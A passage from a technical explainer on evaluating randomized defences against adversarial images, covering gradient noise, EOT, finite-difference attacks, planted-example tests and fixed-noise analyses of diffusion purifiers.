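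The weakened attack also makes much more progress than random search. If the noise in each gradient is twice as large as the signal, one draw gives the right sign 69% of the time, and a step makes 38% of the progress of a perfect step. That is almost five times the 8% that the best of 100,000 random changes achieves. A single gradient step does as badly as random search only when the noise is about ten times the signal.

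Comparing a one-step attack with an iterative one is no more sensitive. The same noisy gradients weaken both attacks, and the iterative attack remains stronger because its errors partly cancel over the steps.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with EOT to the list. They note that even this might not reveal every case.

### How noise spoils the black-box comparison

Black-box attacks are a useful check because they don't need gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes one that changes randomly placed squares of the picture, using only the classifier's output scores. Masked gradients don't affect it, and it beat white-box attacks on some standard benchmarks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public benchmark RobustBench marks an evaluation as possibly flawed if this attack lowers accuracy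 more than the gradient attacks do.

Noise can stop black-box attacks too, because it makes the output scores unreliable. One common type of black-box attack estimates the gradient by finite differences. To find the slope for one pixel value, the attacker classifies the picture twice, once with the value raised by a small amount *h* and once with it lowered by *h*, and computes

$$\frac{L(x + h e) - L(x - h e)}{2h},$$

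where *e* picks out the pixel value in question. Suppose that the true slope is 0.5 and *h* is 0.0001. The two losses should then differ by 0.0001. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 affects each reading, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of 0.0014, which is 14 times the quantity the attacker wants to measure. The estimated slope has the right sign only 53% of the time.

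*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that adding noise with a variance of 10⁻⁶ (a standard deviation of 0.001) to the network's output could prevent finite-difference attacks without affecting accuracy. Noise this small hardly ever changes the label. The paper also reports that white-box and transfer attacks still worked, so the adversarial examples still existed.

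Noise can hurt a finite-difference attack much more than it hurts a white-box one. A white-box attacker computes the exact slope for a single draw of the noise, so noise matters only if the slope differs between draws. A finite-difference attacker, who has only black-box access, subtracts two readings taken under different draws and divides the result by a tiny number, which magnifies any remaining noise. An attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that seem to help will sometimes keep a useless change because the noise made it look helpful.

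This check therefore compares two weakened attacks, and the black-box attack may well be the weaker one even when the white-box attack misses many adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues say that random models are the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks, and Lucas and colleagues count the loss of this check as a drawback of using randomness.

Rakin and colleagues attacked PNI on 200 pictures with ZOO, which estimates gradients from finite differences. The success rate was 57.72%, compared with almost 80% for an adversarially trained network without noise. They took the lower rate as further evidence of robustness, but noise in the weights would also lower it by making ZOO's gradient estimates less accurate.

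A transfer attack avoids this problem because it searches for adversarial examples on a substitute model without noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest using the undefended version of the same network as the substitute. If the resulting pictures fool the noisy model more often than pictures made by running PGD on it directly, the noisy model's gradients are almost certainly masked. If they don't, the evaluator has learned little, since many adversarial examples fail to transfer.

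### Searching a small slice completely

A stronger attack can have a higher overall success rate than a weaker one and still miss pictures that the weaker one breaks. Suppose that PGD breaks 60 pictures out of 100 and a black-box attack breaks 50. If 8 of those 50 are pictures that PGD failed to break, then at least 68 pictures are vulnerable, and PGD broke at most 88% of them (60 of 68). Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks picture by picture.

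This gives an upper limit on the attack's *q*, the share of vulnerable pictures it finds, but the limit is only close to the truth if the other methods find nearly everything. Checking every possible change to a picture would guarantee that, and it is hopeless in 3,072 dimensions. Lucas and colleagues do it in a few dimensions, with a method they call Subspace Grid-sweep:

1. Choose between one and six perpendicular directions in which a picture can change. Together they define a small slice, or subspace, of all the possible changes.
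2. Lay an evenly spaced grid over the part of the slice that is within the budget, and classify the picture at every grid point.
3. Classify the same number of random points in the slice, to catch errors that fall between grid points.
4. Run PGD in the same slice, with 1, 10 or 20 random starts.
5. Count the test pictures for which at least one method found an error, and work out what share of them each method found.

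A grid with n points in each of d directions has nᵈ points in total. Lucas and colleagues used 1,001 points in one dimension. In six dimensions they used nine per direction, for a total of up to 9⁶, or about 531,000.

They applied the method to an undefended network and to k-winners-take-all, the deterministic defence that has a rugged loss and that several groups have broken. The budget was a straight-line distance of 0.5.

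| Search method | Undefended network | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, 1 start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

The experiment needs the undefended network as a baseline because PGD with one start missed 8% of the vulnerable pictures even there. It missed 37% of the defended network's vulnerable pictures, and only the additional 29 points point to masking. Restarts closed most of that gap, which suggests that the defence makes the search get stuck in places that another starting point may avoid.

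On the defended network, random points also found a larger share than PGD with one start. This is one of the five warning signs, but here it comes with an estimate of how much PGD missed.

The gap grew with the number of dimensions in the slice. With 20 starts, PGD found 96% of the defended network's vulnerable pictures in one dimension but only 83% in six, where the grid found all of them. An ordinary attack works in thousands of dimensions, and these results don't show what share it would find. That share might be lower if the trend continues, or higher because more dimensions offer more ways around an obstacle. The percentages are upper limits on PGD's share, because the totals leave out any vulnerable pictures that every method missed.

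The method has a more basic limitation for random classifiers. If a defence is right 99.9% of the time at every point, about 530 of the 531,000 grid points will produce an error by chance, and nearly every picture will look vulnerable. Classifying each grid point 100 times would help separate real weaknesses from chance errors, but would take 53 million classifications per picture.

Lucas and colleagues designed the method for deterministic models and for versions of random defences that always use the same noise. The grid can show whether PGD fails because the loss is rugged or because a step has no derivative. It can't show whether PGD used enough draws of the noise, because the gradients don't vary when the noise is fixed. An attack could therefore do perfectly on this test and still fail against the actual defence because it averaged gradients over too few draws.

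### Planting an adversarial example

Another approach is to make sure that an adversarial example exists and see whether the attack finds it. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues advised anyone who invents an attack to try it on deliberately broken models. Zimmermann and colleagues build the broken model out of the defence itself, so that whatever hinders the attack on the real defence is still present. Their test works as follows for one picture:

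1. Draw 999 random points well inside the budget and one point on its edge, where every pixel value has changed by the full amount. The edge point will be the planted adversarial example.
2. Run the picture and all these points through every layer of the defended network except the last, and record the results, known as features.
3. Train a new last layer that tells two classes apart: the original picture and its inner points in one, and the planted point in the other. If it does not get every point right, skip this picture.
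4. Attack the new two-class network with the same attack and settings as in the original evaluation. The attack succeeds if it finds any allowed change that switches the label.
5. Try a few hundred random points as well, to see how easy the task is.

The last layer labels the original picture as one class and the planted point, which is within the budget, as the other. An adversarial example therefore exists, so if the attack finds none, its search is at fault. Zimmermann and colleagues repeat this for 512 CIFAR-10 pictures and require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them.

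The evaluator can adjust how hard the test is by moving the boundary between the two classes. Zimmermann and colleagues put it 99.9% of the way from the nearest inner point to the planted one, measured in feature space, so that only a small region counts as a success. They tried this on a defence whose accuracy had been 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% under three different attacks. As they moved the boundary closer to the planted point, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, but the strongest still succeeded every time.

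One recommendation is to start with the hardest version of the test and make it easier until the attack passes. But an evaluator could make the test so easy that any attack would pass. Comparing the attack with random points exposes this problem, because if they succeed about as often as the attack does, passing is not evidence that the attack works.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, all of which better attacks had already broken or broke during the study. Eleven of the evaluations failed the test, including the one for the defence whose accuracy dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less after a fix to the code. The original attack had found a planted example for only 4% of the pictures, and the corrected attack found one for all of them. With only 13 cases, the share of bad evaluations that the test would catch could be anywhere from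 about 55% to 98%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed pictures away from the label the network had predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because its two-class network makes no mistakes on the original pictures. In the other, random points succeeded on over 75% of the pictures, so the test was too easy, and the experimenters couldn't make it hard enough.

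For four of the 13 defences, an attack that had greatly reduced accuracy still failed the test, scoring below 95%. These attacks may have had room for improvement, but the test can also be harder than breaking the real defence, because the attack has to find one tiny region. The test score is therefore not an estimate of *q*. A very low score is good evidence that the attack is too weak, but an attack with a high score may still be too weak for other reasons.

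Defences that detect adversarial examples and refuse to classify them need two versions of the test. In the normal version, the attack must find a planted point that the detector does not flag. In the inverted version, it must find a point that the detector does flag. An attack that ignores the detector cannot aim for such a point. The original attack on one such defence scored 26% on the normal version and 63% on the inverted version. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

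With a random network, the guarantee no longer holds. The planted point's features change with each draw, and the point is so close to the boundary that a small change may put it on the wrong side. The network might label it wrongly on one draw and correctly on the next. A good attack could therefore fail the test because it had no reliable adversarial example to find, while a chance error could let a poor attack pass.

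An evaluator could adapt the test by recording every point's features under many draws of the noise, training the last layer on all of them, and leaving more room around the planted point. Before running the attack, the evaluator would confirm that the network mislabels the planted point and labels the original correctly on nearly all of a new set of draws. This version would keep the noise in the gradients, so it could reveal that the attack used too few draws, which a grid search with constant noise could not.

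### Checking the attack's own run

Pintor and colleagues look for evidence of failure in the attack itself. They define six indicators, each with a suggested fix.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more close to the picture | Average the gradients |
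| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a picture that isn't one | Return the best picture found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps made at least 1% of the total progress | More steps, or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The returned picture fools a substitute model but not the defence | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails without a budget | Change the loss |

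The evaluator checks the first two indicators on ten pictures before running the full attack, because the attack is pointless if the gradients are useless. After fixing any problem, the evaluator runs the attack on all the pictures, checks the next three indicators, and repeats the attack where necessary. If the attack still fails and none of the five indicators has triggered, the evaluator finally runs it on ten pictures with no limit on how much it can change them, a check also listed by Athalye and colleagues.

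The indicator for unstable predictions matters most for noisy defences. It compares the loss *L*₀ at the picture with the losses *L*₁ to *L*ₛ at *s* = 100 random points within a distance of 0.001:

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

The loss of a smooth, deterministic network barely changes over such a short distance, so *V* is close to zero. *V* is larger when the loss is rugged or the defence adds fresh noise.

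Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences that other researchers had already broken, using 100 pictures for each model. One defence transforms the picture at random. Under the original attack, its predictions were unstable on all ten pictures tested, and the attack was still making progress on 90% of pictures when it stopped. Averaging the gradients, running the attack for longer and returning the best picture lowered accuracy from 32% to 0%. The same fixes lowered the accuracy of another defence, k-winners-take-all, from 67% to 9%, but two indicators still triggered, so 9% probably overstates its robustness. An automatic version of PGD, which chooses its own step sizes but doesn't average gradients, had lowered accuracy only to 12% for the random transformations and 28% for k-winners-take-all.

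No indicator triggered for two networks whose evaluations were thought to be sound, one undefended and one adversarially trained. In a further test of six recent robust models, attacks with no limit on how much they could change a picture failed on two to ten of the ten pictures tried, depending on the model. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. The failures show a fault in the attacks, but they do not show that the models' scores are too high, because an attack that gets stuck far from the original picture may still search well within 8/255.

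Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a run that triggers none of their indicators does little to show that the attack worked. The same is true of the five warning signs. Three of the indicators can also mislead when the model is randomised.

Silent success is the most dangerous of these indicators. Over 100 steps, even a fairly accurate classifier is likely to make a chance error, which can trigger the indicator. The fix is to return the best picture found, but that may be one the classifier usually gets right. This is only safe if the attacker compares the pictures over many draws of the noise and the evaluator scores the chosen one on fresh noise.

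The indicator for incomplete optimisation uses the best loss recorded so far. When each loss value includes noise, one lucky value early in the run can be better than all later ones. The indicator then doesn't trigger, even though the average loss is still improving.

The indicator of unstable predictions measures how much the loss varies relative to its size, but the attack depends on how much the gradient varies relative to its average. When the network classifies a picture confidently, the loss might be 0.010 on one draw of the noise and 0.012 on the next. That 20% variation triggers the indicator even if both gradients point the same way. When the loss is large, a variation of a few per cent stays below the threshold but may still hide the small improvement that one step makes.

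An evaluator can test the gradients more directly by averaging two separate sets of draws and counting how many pixel values have the same sign in both averages. Pure noise gives 50% agreement. When the noise is ten times the signal, two single draws also agree on about 50% of the values, while two averages of 100 draws agree on 73%. Low agreement means that the attack needs more draws, or many more small steps. High agreement shows that the attacker has a good estimate of the average gradient, but following it may still lead to a picture that the defence classifies correctly, as it did with the two classifiers and the coin.

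## What does fixing the noise reveal?

An evaluator can remove the gradient noise from an attack by fixing the defence's noise to a single draw, which the attacker knows in advance and the evaluator reuses for scoring. The classifier is then deterministic, so PGD can use the gradient of the exact model it has to fool, without averaging over draws. A picture misclassified during the search will also be misclassified when the evaluator scores it.

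Accuracy under attack should be lower with fixed noise than with hidden noise, and the test measures the difference. Three groups have tried it on diffusion purification, and their accuracy with fixed noise ranges from 17% to 67%.

A purifier draws new noise at many steps, and an evaluator who fixes the noise has to reproduce all of it. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, calculated a separate random seed for each picture and each step. Each picture had its own noise, which stayed the same every time the picture went through the purifier, so their score averages over as many draws as there are pictures. Fixing the noise did not damage the classifier, whose accuracy without an attack was 85.8% with fixed noise and 86.0% with fresh noise.

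### How much of the noise the attacker needs to know

Diffusion purification adds noise to the picture in its forward stage and removes it in its reverse stage, which usually also uses noise of its own. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues revealed each kind of noise separately to the attacker. They built a purifier from DDPM, a widely used diffusion model, and attacked it on 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures at a budget of 8/255.

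| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward only | 45.41% |
| Reverse only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Accuracy fell by about 2 points when the attacker knew the forward noise, by 12 with the reverse noise, and by 30 with both. Hiding either kind of noise from the attacker was enough to preserve much of the accuracy.

The same experiment on DDIM, a variant whose reverse stage adds no noise, supports this. It scored 42.19% with hidden noise and lost almost all of its robustness once the attacker knew the forward noise, which was the only noise it had. DiffPure's designers had argued that the forward noise washes out the attacker's changes. Liu and colleagues reason that if this were the main protection, revealing the forward noise should have affected both purifiers in much the same way.

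They conclude that these purifiers rely mainly on randomness and are poor at removing adversarial changes. The purification itself must still provide some protection, because accuracy under attack was 16.80% with all the noise known, compared with 0.00% for the classifier without a purifier. Training the diffusion model on adversarial changes raised accuracy with both known and hidden noise, which suggests that designers can improve the purification directly.

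### Splitting the score in two

Yuezhang and Wei turn the comparison into a formula:

accuracy under attack = accuracy with fixed noise + randomness residual.

They call the first term "bona fide" robustness. The residual is whatever is left of the score, and they attribute it to gradient masking.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment used a DDPM purifier, 1,000 pictures and 40-step PGD attacks, with 15 draws per step when they used EOT. On ImageNet they used 200 pictures and a budget of 4/255. They used BPDA there because computing gradients through the whole purifier would have taken too long.

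| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden noise, one draw per step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Hidden noise, EOT | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Fixed, known noise | 23.7% | 29.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the residual is 48.2 points with one draw per step and 35.6 points with EOT. The defence was the same in both cases, so the residual depends partly on the attack. At least 12.6 of the 48.2 points came from search failure. The ImageNet figures are less reliable because BPDA's gradients are approximate, and an attack with exact gradients might lower all three.

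### What the purifier does to a picture

To explain the fixed-noise term, Yuezhang and Wei measured how the purifier moves pictures. They made small random changes to a picture, each with a straight-line length of about 1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and purified the results. The purified pictures lay about 3.28 from their common centre when the noise was fresh each time, but only 0.24 from it when the noise was fixed.

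The internal noise therefore affects the output far more than the changes to the input do. Yuezhang and Wei put the ratio at about 170, but this compares variances, which are squared distances. In terms of distance, the noise moves the output about 13 times as far as the input changes do.

Purification also does not bring an attacked picture back to the original. In one test, the distance between the attacked pictures and the originals grew from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards. The purifier produces a somewhat different picture, and the noise mostly determines which one.

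Under fixed noise, the protection comes from compression, which means that inputs that start close together end up even closer. The compression rate is the length of a change after purification divided by its length before. For the CIFAR-10 purifier it averages 0.231, so a change of eight levels per pixel shrinks to the strength of about two levels before it reaches the classifier. Most of the compression happens in the reverse stage, because each denoising step pulls nearby pictures towards the same natural-looking one.

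Adding more noise makes the compression stronger, and accuracy against fixed noise rises with it:

| Noise steps | Compression rate | Accuracy with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

Yuezhang and Wei roughly predicted the fixed-noise score without attacking the purifier. They measured how large a change the classifier alone could withstand on each picture, then calculated how many pictures would still be classified correctly under an attack shrunk by the compression rate. The predicted and measured scores were 26.0% and 23.7% for the DDPM purifier, 10.6% and 10.9% for DDIM, and 40.9% and 34.9% for a version of DDPM with no forward noise.

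The prediction needs no gradients through the purifier, so the agreement is some evidence that PGD did not miss much once the noise was fixed. The predictions may be a little high for DDPM because the compression rate is an average over random changes, while an attacker can look for changes that the purifier compresses less, such as those that turn one natural-looking picture into another.

### The angle between two attacks

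The explanation of the residual rests on geometry. Suppose that a picture is misclassified once the attacker's change reaches far enough in one particular direction, and that movement in other directions hardly matters. If the change has length ε and its cosine with that direction is ρ, only ρε of it is useful. The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. The attack then works if

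$$\rho\,\varepsilon > \gamma,$$

where γ is the distance to the error along the critical direction. If γ is a quarter of ε, for example, the attack needs a cosine above 0.25.

Yuezhang and Wei tested this model on an ordinary classifier without noise. They started with a random change and gradually turned it towards the adversarial direction, keeping its length constant. For most pictures, accuracy dropped abruptly, as the model predicts.

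In a diffusion purifier, each draw of the noise has its own critical direction. Running PGD under two different fixed draws produced image changes with an average cosine of only 0.08. When images attacked under one draw were tested on another, accuracy was 77.4%, not far below the 86% without an attack. Averaging gradients with EOT raised the cosine with the fixed-noise attack to 0.17.

The residual shrank as the cosine grew. But all the hidden-noise attacks had cosines below about 0.2, and the only other point was the fixed-noise attack, whose cosine is 1 by definition, so nothing was measured in between. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they increased the number of draws per step. The attack direction moved closer to the fixed-noise direction and accuracy fell, though each additional draw had a smaller effect.

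Yuezhang and Wei argue that EOT amounts to a transfer attack, because it optimises against an average over many noise draws but is then tested on a single one. That description is fair, but EOT still makes sense for an attacker who can't see the noise and has only one attempt. This attacker needs a picture that works on as many draws as possible, and has no way of finding the fixed-noise direction.

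If the directions for two random draws of the noise have an average cosine of *c*, no single direction can have an average cosine above √*c* with the directions for all the draws. (The best choice is to point along their mean. The mean of these unit-length directions has length √*c*, which is also its average cosine with them.) The reported value of *c* is 0.082, so the limit is about 0.29. Hiding the noise therefore handicaps the attacker, because even a perfect average would stay far from 1. But EOT reached only 0.17, so a better attack on hidden noise could still get closer to the limit.

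These cosines can't be converted into accuracy. Yuezhang and Wei found that real attacks did more damage than their cosines alone would predict. Some changes could also fool the model on many draws of the noise without resembling the change PGD happens to find for any one of them.

### A deterministic purifier that kept 67%

In 2023, Lucas and colleagues used a similar test to argue that randomness contributes little to robustness. They made DiffPure deterministic by resetting the seed for its initial noise before every prediction, then attacked it with a version of PGD from AutoAttack. The deterministic version was 67% accurate under attack, compared with 88% for the random version. Accuracy was 83% when the defence alternated between two noise draws, and with three it matched the random version. Because the deterministic version kept 76% of the random version's accuracy, they concluded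 that most of the robustness came from denoising.

Poor gradients could account for much of the difference between their 67% and the later 16.8%. Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code, which Nie and colleagues had designed to compute gradients with the adjoint method. That method proved unreliable, and if the attack used it, fixing the noise would not have repaired the gradients. With hidden noise, Lee and Kim lowered DiffPure's score by 27.5 points just by replacing the adjoint gradients. The effect could be larger or smaller when the noise is fixed, so we can't subtract 27.5 from the difference of about 50 points between the two fixed-noise scores.

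Some of the noise may also have stayed hidden. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but its reverse stage adds noise too. If resetting the seed did not also fix that noise, their test was closer to the one where Liu and colleagues revealed only the forward noise, and accuracy stayed at 45.41%. The difference between that and 16.80% is another 28.6 points. Poor gradients and unfixed noise could together explain the whole conflict, but only repeating the experiment with exact gradients and all the noise fixed would show how much each contributed.

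Liu and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy without any attack at 89.26%, so the attack that left the random version at 88% seems to have had almost no effect. Nie and colleagues, who proposed DiffPure, had already reduced its accuracy to about 71%. Either the 2023 attack was much weaker or its budget was smaller. Dividing 67 by 88 can't show what share of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising if neither number is close to the defence's true robustness.

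The comparison has another fault, because AutoAttack accepts a picture after a single wrong answer. When Liu and colleagues changed the code to test candidates 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy, DiffPure's score fell from 62.11% to 56.25%. This fault is harmless when the noise is fixed, since a wrong answer repeats. The fault could therefore make a random defence look better than its deterministic version even if hiding the noise gave no protection.

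Lucas and colleagues also made deterministic versions of two other defences, including randomised smoothing. Once randomised smoothing took a vote over about five noisy copies of the picture, PGD did equally well whether the copies had fresh noise or the same known noise every time. The researchers attribute the defence's robustness to combining several predictions near the original picture, which does not require the noise to be secret. However, fixing the noise invalidates the defence's proof of robustness, which assumes that the copies are a random sample.

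The other defence adds noise and then adjusts the picture until a model rates it as more natural. Its random and deterministic versions also scored almost the same, which suggests that the hidden noise added little to the score. The remaining score may still not reflect robustness, because bad gradients through the adjustment process would stop the attack on both versions.

### Three parts of a reported score

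The randomness residual combines two different things. An attacker who can't see the noise really is at a disadvantage, and would be even with a perfect search. The attack used in an evaluation may also have missed a picture that fools most draws. To separate them, let *F* be the accuracy that a perfect attack would leave with fixed, known noise, *H* the accuracy that a perfect attack would leave with hidden noise, and *A* the reported accuracy, scored on one fresh draw. Then

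$$A = F + (H - F) + (A - H).$$

*F* is the accuracy that remains when the noise is fixed, *H* − *F* is the accuracy gained by hiding the noise from the attacker, and *A* − *H* is the accuracy that remains only because the attack failed to find adversarial inputs that exist.

In the earlier example where a poor attack left the coin-tossing defence at 100%, the three parts are 0, 50 and 50 points. We also know all three parts for a real defence, random resizing and padding. Its reported accuracy under attack of 32.8% fell to zero under an attack without access to the noise, so *H* and *F* are both zero and the entire score was search failure.

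In the best-known series of scores for diffusion purification, accuracy is roughly 71% in the original evaluation, 46% under a stronger attack on hidden noise, and at most 17% with fixed noise. The fall from 71% to 46% shows that at least 25 points of the original score came from search failure, meaning that the original attack missed inputs that fool the defence. The 29 points between 46% and 17% could come from either the protection that hidden noise gives or more search failure.

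The 71% and 46% are for DiffPure, but the 17% is for the DDPM purifier, which uses a smaller diffusion network. Liu and colleagues ran the same 20-step attack on both, with the noise hidden from the attacker, and accuracy was 55.96% for DiffPure and 47.27% for the DDPM purifier. DiffPure might therefore keep more than 17% accuracy with fixed noise.

Comparing scores from a single study is safer. Liu and colleagues also ran a longer attack on the DDPM purifier, with 200 steps instead of 20 and 20 draws per step instead of 10, which lowered the hidden-noise score from 47.27% to 41.02%. The table shows the three-part split for all of these results, in percentage points.

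| Series | Reported score | Survives fixed noise (at most) | Search failure (at least) | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed studies | 71 | 17 | 25 | 29 |
| Yuezhang and Wei, CIFAR-10 | 71.9 | 23.7 | 12.6 | 35.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 47.3 | 16.8 | 6.3 | 24.2 |

(The 71.9% in the second row is similar to DiffPure's original score only by coincidence. It comes from a different purifier and a different attack.)

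The last two rows describe nearly the same defence. Both studies used a DDPM purifier with the same amount of noise, the same type of classifier and the first thousand or so CIFAR-10 test pictures, although the classifiers were trained separately. Yet EOT left accuracy at 59.3% in one study and 47.27% in the other, even though the attack that gave 59.3% used three times as many gradients.

A likely reason is the step size. Yuezhang and Wei used 40 steps of a thirtieth of the budget, or about a quarter of a level each, whereas Liu and colleagues used steps of two levels. With the smaller steps, a pixel value had to move the same way on at least 30 of the 40 steps to reach the limit. That is hard when noise keeps flipping the sign of the gradient, and much easier when the noise is fixed. Yuezhang and Wei's EOT attack moved pictures an average of 1.19 from the originals. Random noise within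 the budget gives a distance of 1.00, and moving every value to the limit would give 1.74. A good part of the 35.6 unresolved points in the second row is therefore probably due to search failure.

### Why the last two parts are hard to separate

To separate search failure from the value of hidden noise, an evaluator needs to know *H*. Finding *H* requires finding the picture within the budget that the defence gets wrong on the most draws. Every attack on hidden noise gives only an upper limit on *H*.

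The fixed-noise score also comes from an attack, so it is not a true lower limit. If better attacks reduced it from 17% to 10%, *H* could be as low as 10%. Search failure in the mixed series could then account for anywhere from 25 to 61 points, and hiding the noise for anywhere from 0 to 36. A true lower limit requires a proof that no single picture fools more than a certain share of the draws.

Liu and colleagues tried to test the value of hidden noise more directly. They gave the attacker a list of 128 possible draws. As in the coin example, the attacker knew every option but not which one would come up. They then averaged the gradients over the whole list, which gave an exact average. The resulting change raised the loss much less than a change aimed at one known draw. They conclude that randomness improves robustness even against an attacker who knows all the options.

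This design suits the question well because it removes the noise from the gradient estimate but keeps the attacker's real disadvantage. However, the attack took only one gradient step, and the experiment measured loss, not accuracy, on 128 pictures. The average gradient can also be a poor guide when different draws need different changes. The result shows that one obvious direction does not work well on all the draws, but a longer search with other objectives might still find one that does.

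An evaluator could extend the experiment by starting with one known noise draw and gradually adding more, running a full attack each time. Lucas and colleagues alternated between two draws, and accuracy rose from 67% to 83% when they added the second. It would be useful to know how much of that rise remains when the attacker averages the gradients for both draws at every step.

### A secret or an obstruction?

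Yuezhang and Wei measured the same kind of gap as Liu and colleagues but interpreted it in the opposite way. Yuezhang and Wei attribute the gap to gradient masking and treat only the fixed-noise score as genuine, while Liu and colleagues see it as robustness that comes from randomness.

There is a good case for treating the noise as a legitimate secret, because a defender can draw it after the picture arrives and never has to reveal it. A password is useful even though it fails against someone who knows it. On this view, *H* is the right measure for an attacker with one attempt, and the fixed-noise score applies only if the seed leaks or the random number generator is predictable. Calling only the fixed-noise part "bona fide" would give the coin-tossing defence no credit for its 50%.

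But a defender can claim *H* only after somebody has measured it, and evaluations of purifiers have repeatedly reported a higher figure. On the evidence so far, at least 25 of the original 71 points came from obstruction. Some of the remaining 29 probably come from keeping the draw secret, since different draws have such different critical directions. Wang and colleagues also found many pictures that fooled DiffPure on some draws and not on others. Neither finding shows how many points come from secrecy.

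To improve these defences, Liu and colleagues recommend making the attack gradients more variable, for two reasons. More variation makes the average gradient harder to estimate from a limited number of draws. It also moves the best direction for each draw further from the average, however well the attacker estimates that average. The first effect is search failure, which an attacker can overcome with more computation, but the second is a real benefit of hiding the noise.

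Adding another source of noise to DiffPure's reverse stage raised its accuracy under attack from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 89.26% to 85.25%. The gain could come from greater robustness or from a gradient that is harder for the attacker to estimate. Repeating the attack with many more draws of the noise per step would help to show which. If the gain disappears, the extra noise had only made the gradient harder to estimate, and the defender lost four points of ordinary accuracy without becoming more robust.

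## Can noise make a classifier robust?

Gao and colleagues argue that random preprocessing resists attack by making the model err, and that its protection fades as the model learns to ignore the noise. But other researchers have proved that some noisy classifiers withstand every attack, known or unknown, that changes the input by no more than a set amount.

### Robustness from errors

The argument against noise starts with an example in which each input is a single number *x* instead of a picture. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. Inputs of class +1 follow a bell curve centred on +1, inputs of class −1 follow one centred on −1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may shift each input by up to ε = 0.5, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1. The defence then goes through four stages.

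1. **Undefended.** The classifier answers +1 if *x* is positive and −1 otherwise. It is right Φ(1) = 84.1% of the time. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.5 towards the other class reduces this to Φ(0.5) = 69.1%.
2. **Noise added.** The defence adds noise with a mean of 1, but the classifier still divides the classes at zero. The curves now centre on 2 and 0, and their standard deviation is √2. The classifier gets 92.1% of class +1 right but only half of class −1, or 71.1% overall. Under attack, the two shares are 85.6% and 36.2%, or 60.9% overall.
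3. **Retrained.** Training on noisy inputs moves the dividing line to 1, halfway between the curves. Accuracy is Φ(1/√2) = 76.0% without an attack and Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8% with one.
4. **Majority vote.** Over many draws the noise cancels out, and the vote gives the same answers as the undefended classifier.

| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct inputs that survive |
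|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The attacker's best move is the same for every draw of the noise, so hiding the noise does not help the defence in this case. The attack also involves no search that could fail.

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. By this measure, adding noise helps, but retraining and voting remove the benefit. Gao and colleagues prove that, throughout their setting, the protection strictly decreases as the classifier becomes more invariant, meaning that its answers depend less on the noise.

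Counting all inputs reverses the result. The noisy classifier then has the lowest accuracy of the four under attack, and the undefended one ties for the highest. The attack lowers the undefended classifier's accuracy by 15.0 points and the noisy one's by only 10.2, but the noise had already lowered the noisy classifier's accuracy by 13.0 points. The noisy classifier already misclassified many inputs that the attack could have changed, so the last column excludes them.

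The effect becomes absurd when the noise is much larger. With σ at 10 and the classifier retrained, accuracy is 54.0% without an attack and 52.0% with one. The attack leaves 96.3% of the classifier's correct answers unchanged, even though the classifier does little better than a coin toss.

The example is less informative about whether noise could ever help, because the undefended classifier was already as good as possible. After the attacker's shift, the two bell curves centre on +0.5 and −0.5, and no classifier, random or not, can be right more than 69.1% of the time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, also prove that a majority vote under Gaussian (normally distributed) noise never changes the answers of a two-class linear classifier like this one.

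Neural networks leave more room for improvement. Suppose an input is a single number, and a classifier labels every nearby number correctly except those in a strip 0.1 wide that begins 0.2 away. An attacker who can move the input by up to 0.5 can put it in the strip and cause an error every time. If the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, at most 8% of the noisy copies land in the strip, wherever the attacker moves the input. One noisy prediction is right at least 92% of the time, and a majority vote over many copies is almost always right.

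### What happened when real networks learned the noise

Gao and colleagues tested their argument with a ResNet-34 network and Imagenette images. They put a random defence in front of the network, then fine-tuned it on the defence's output. They attacked it before, during and after fine-tuning, with an attack budget of 8/255. Each classification was decided by a majority vote of 500 predictions.

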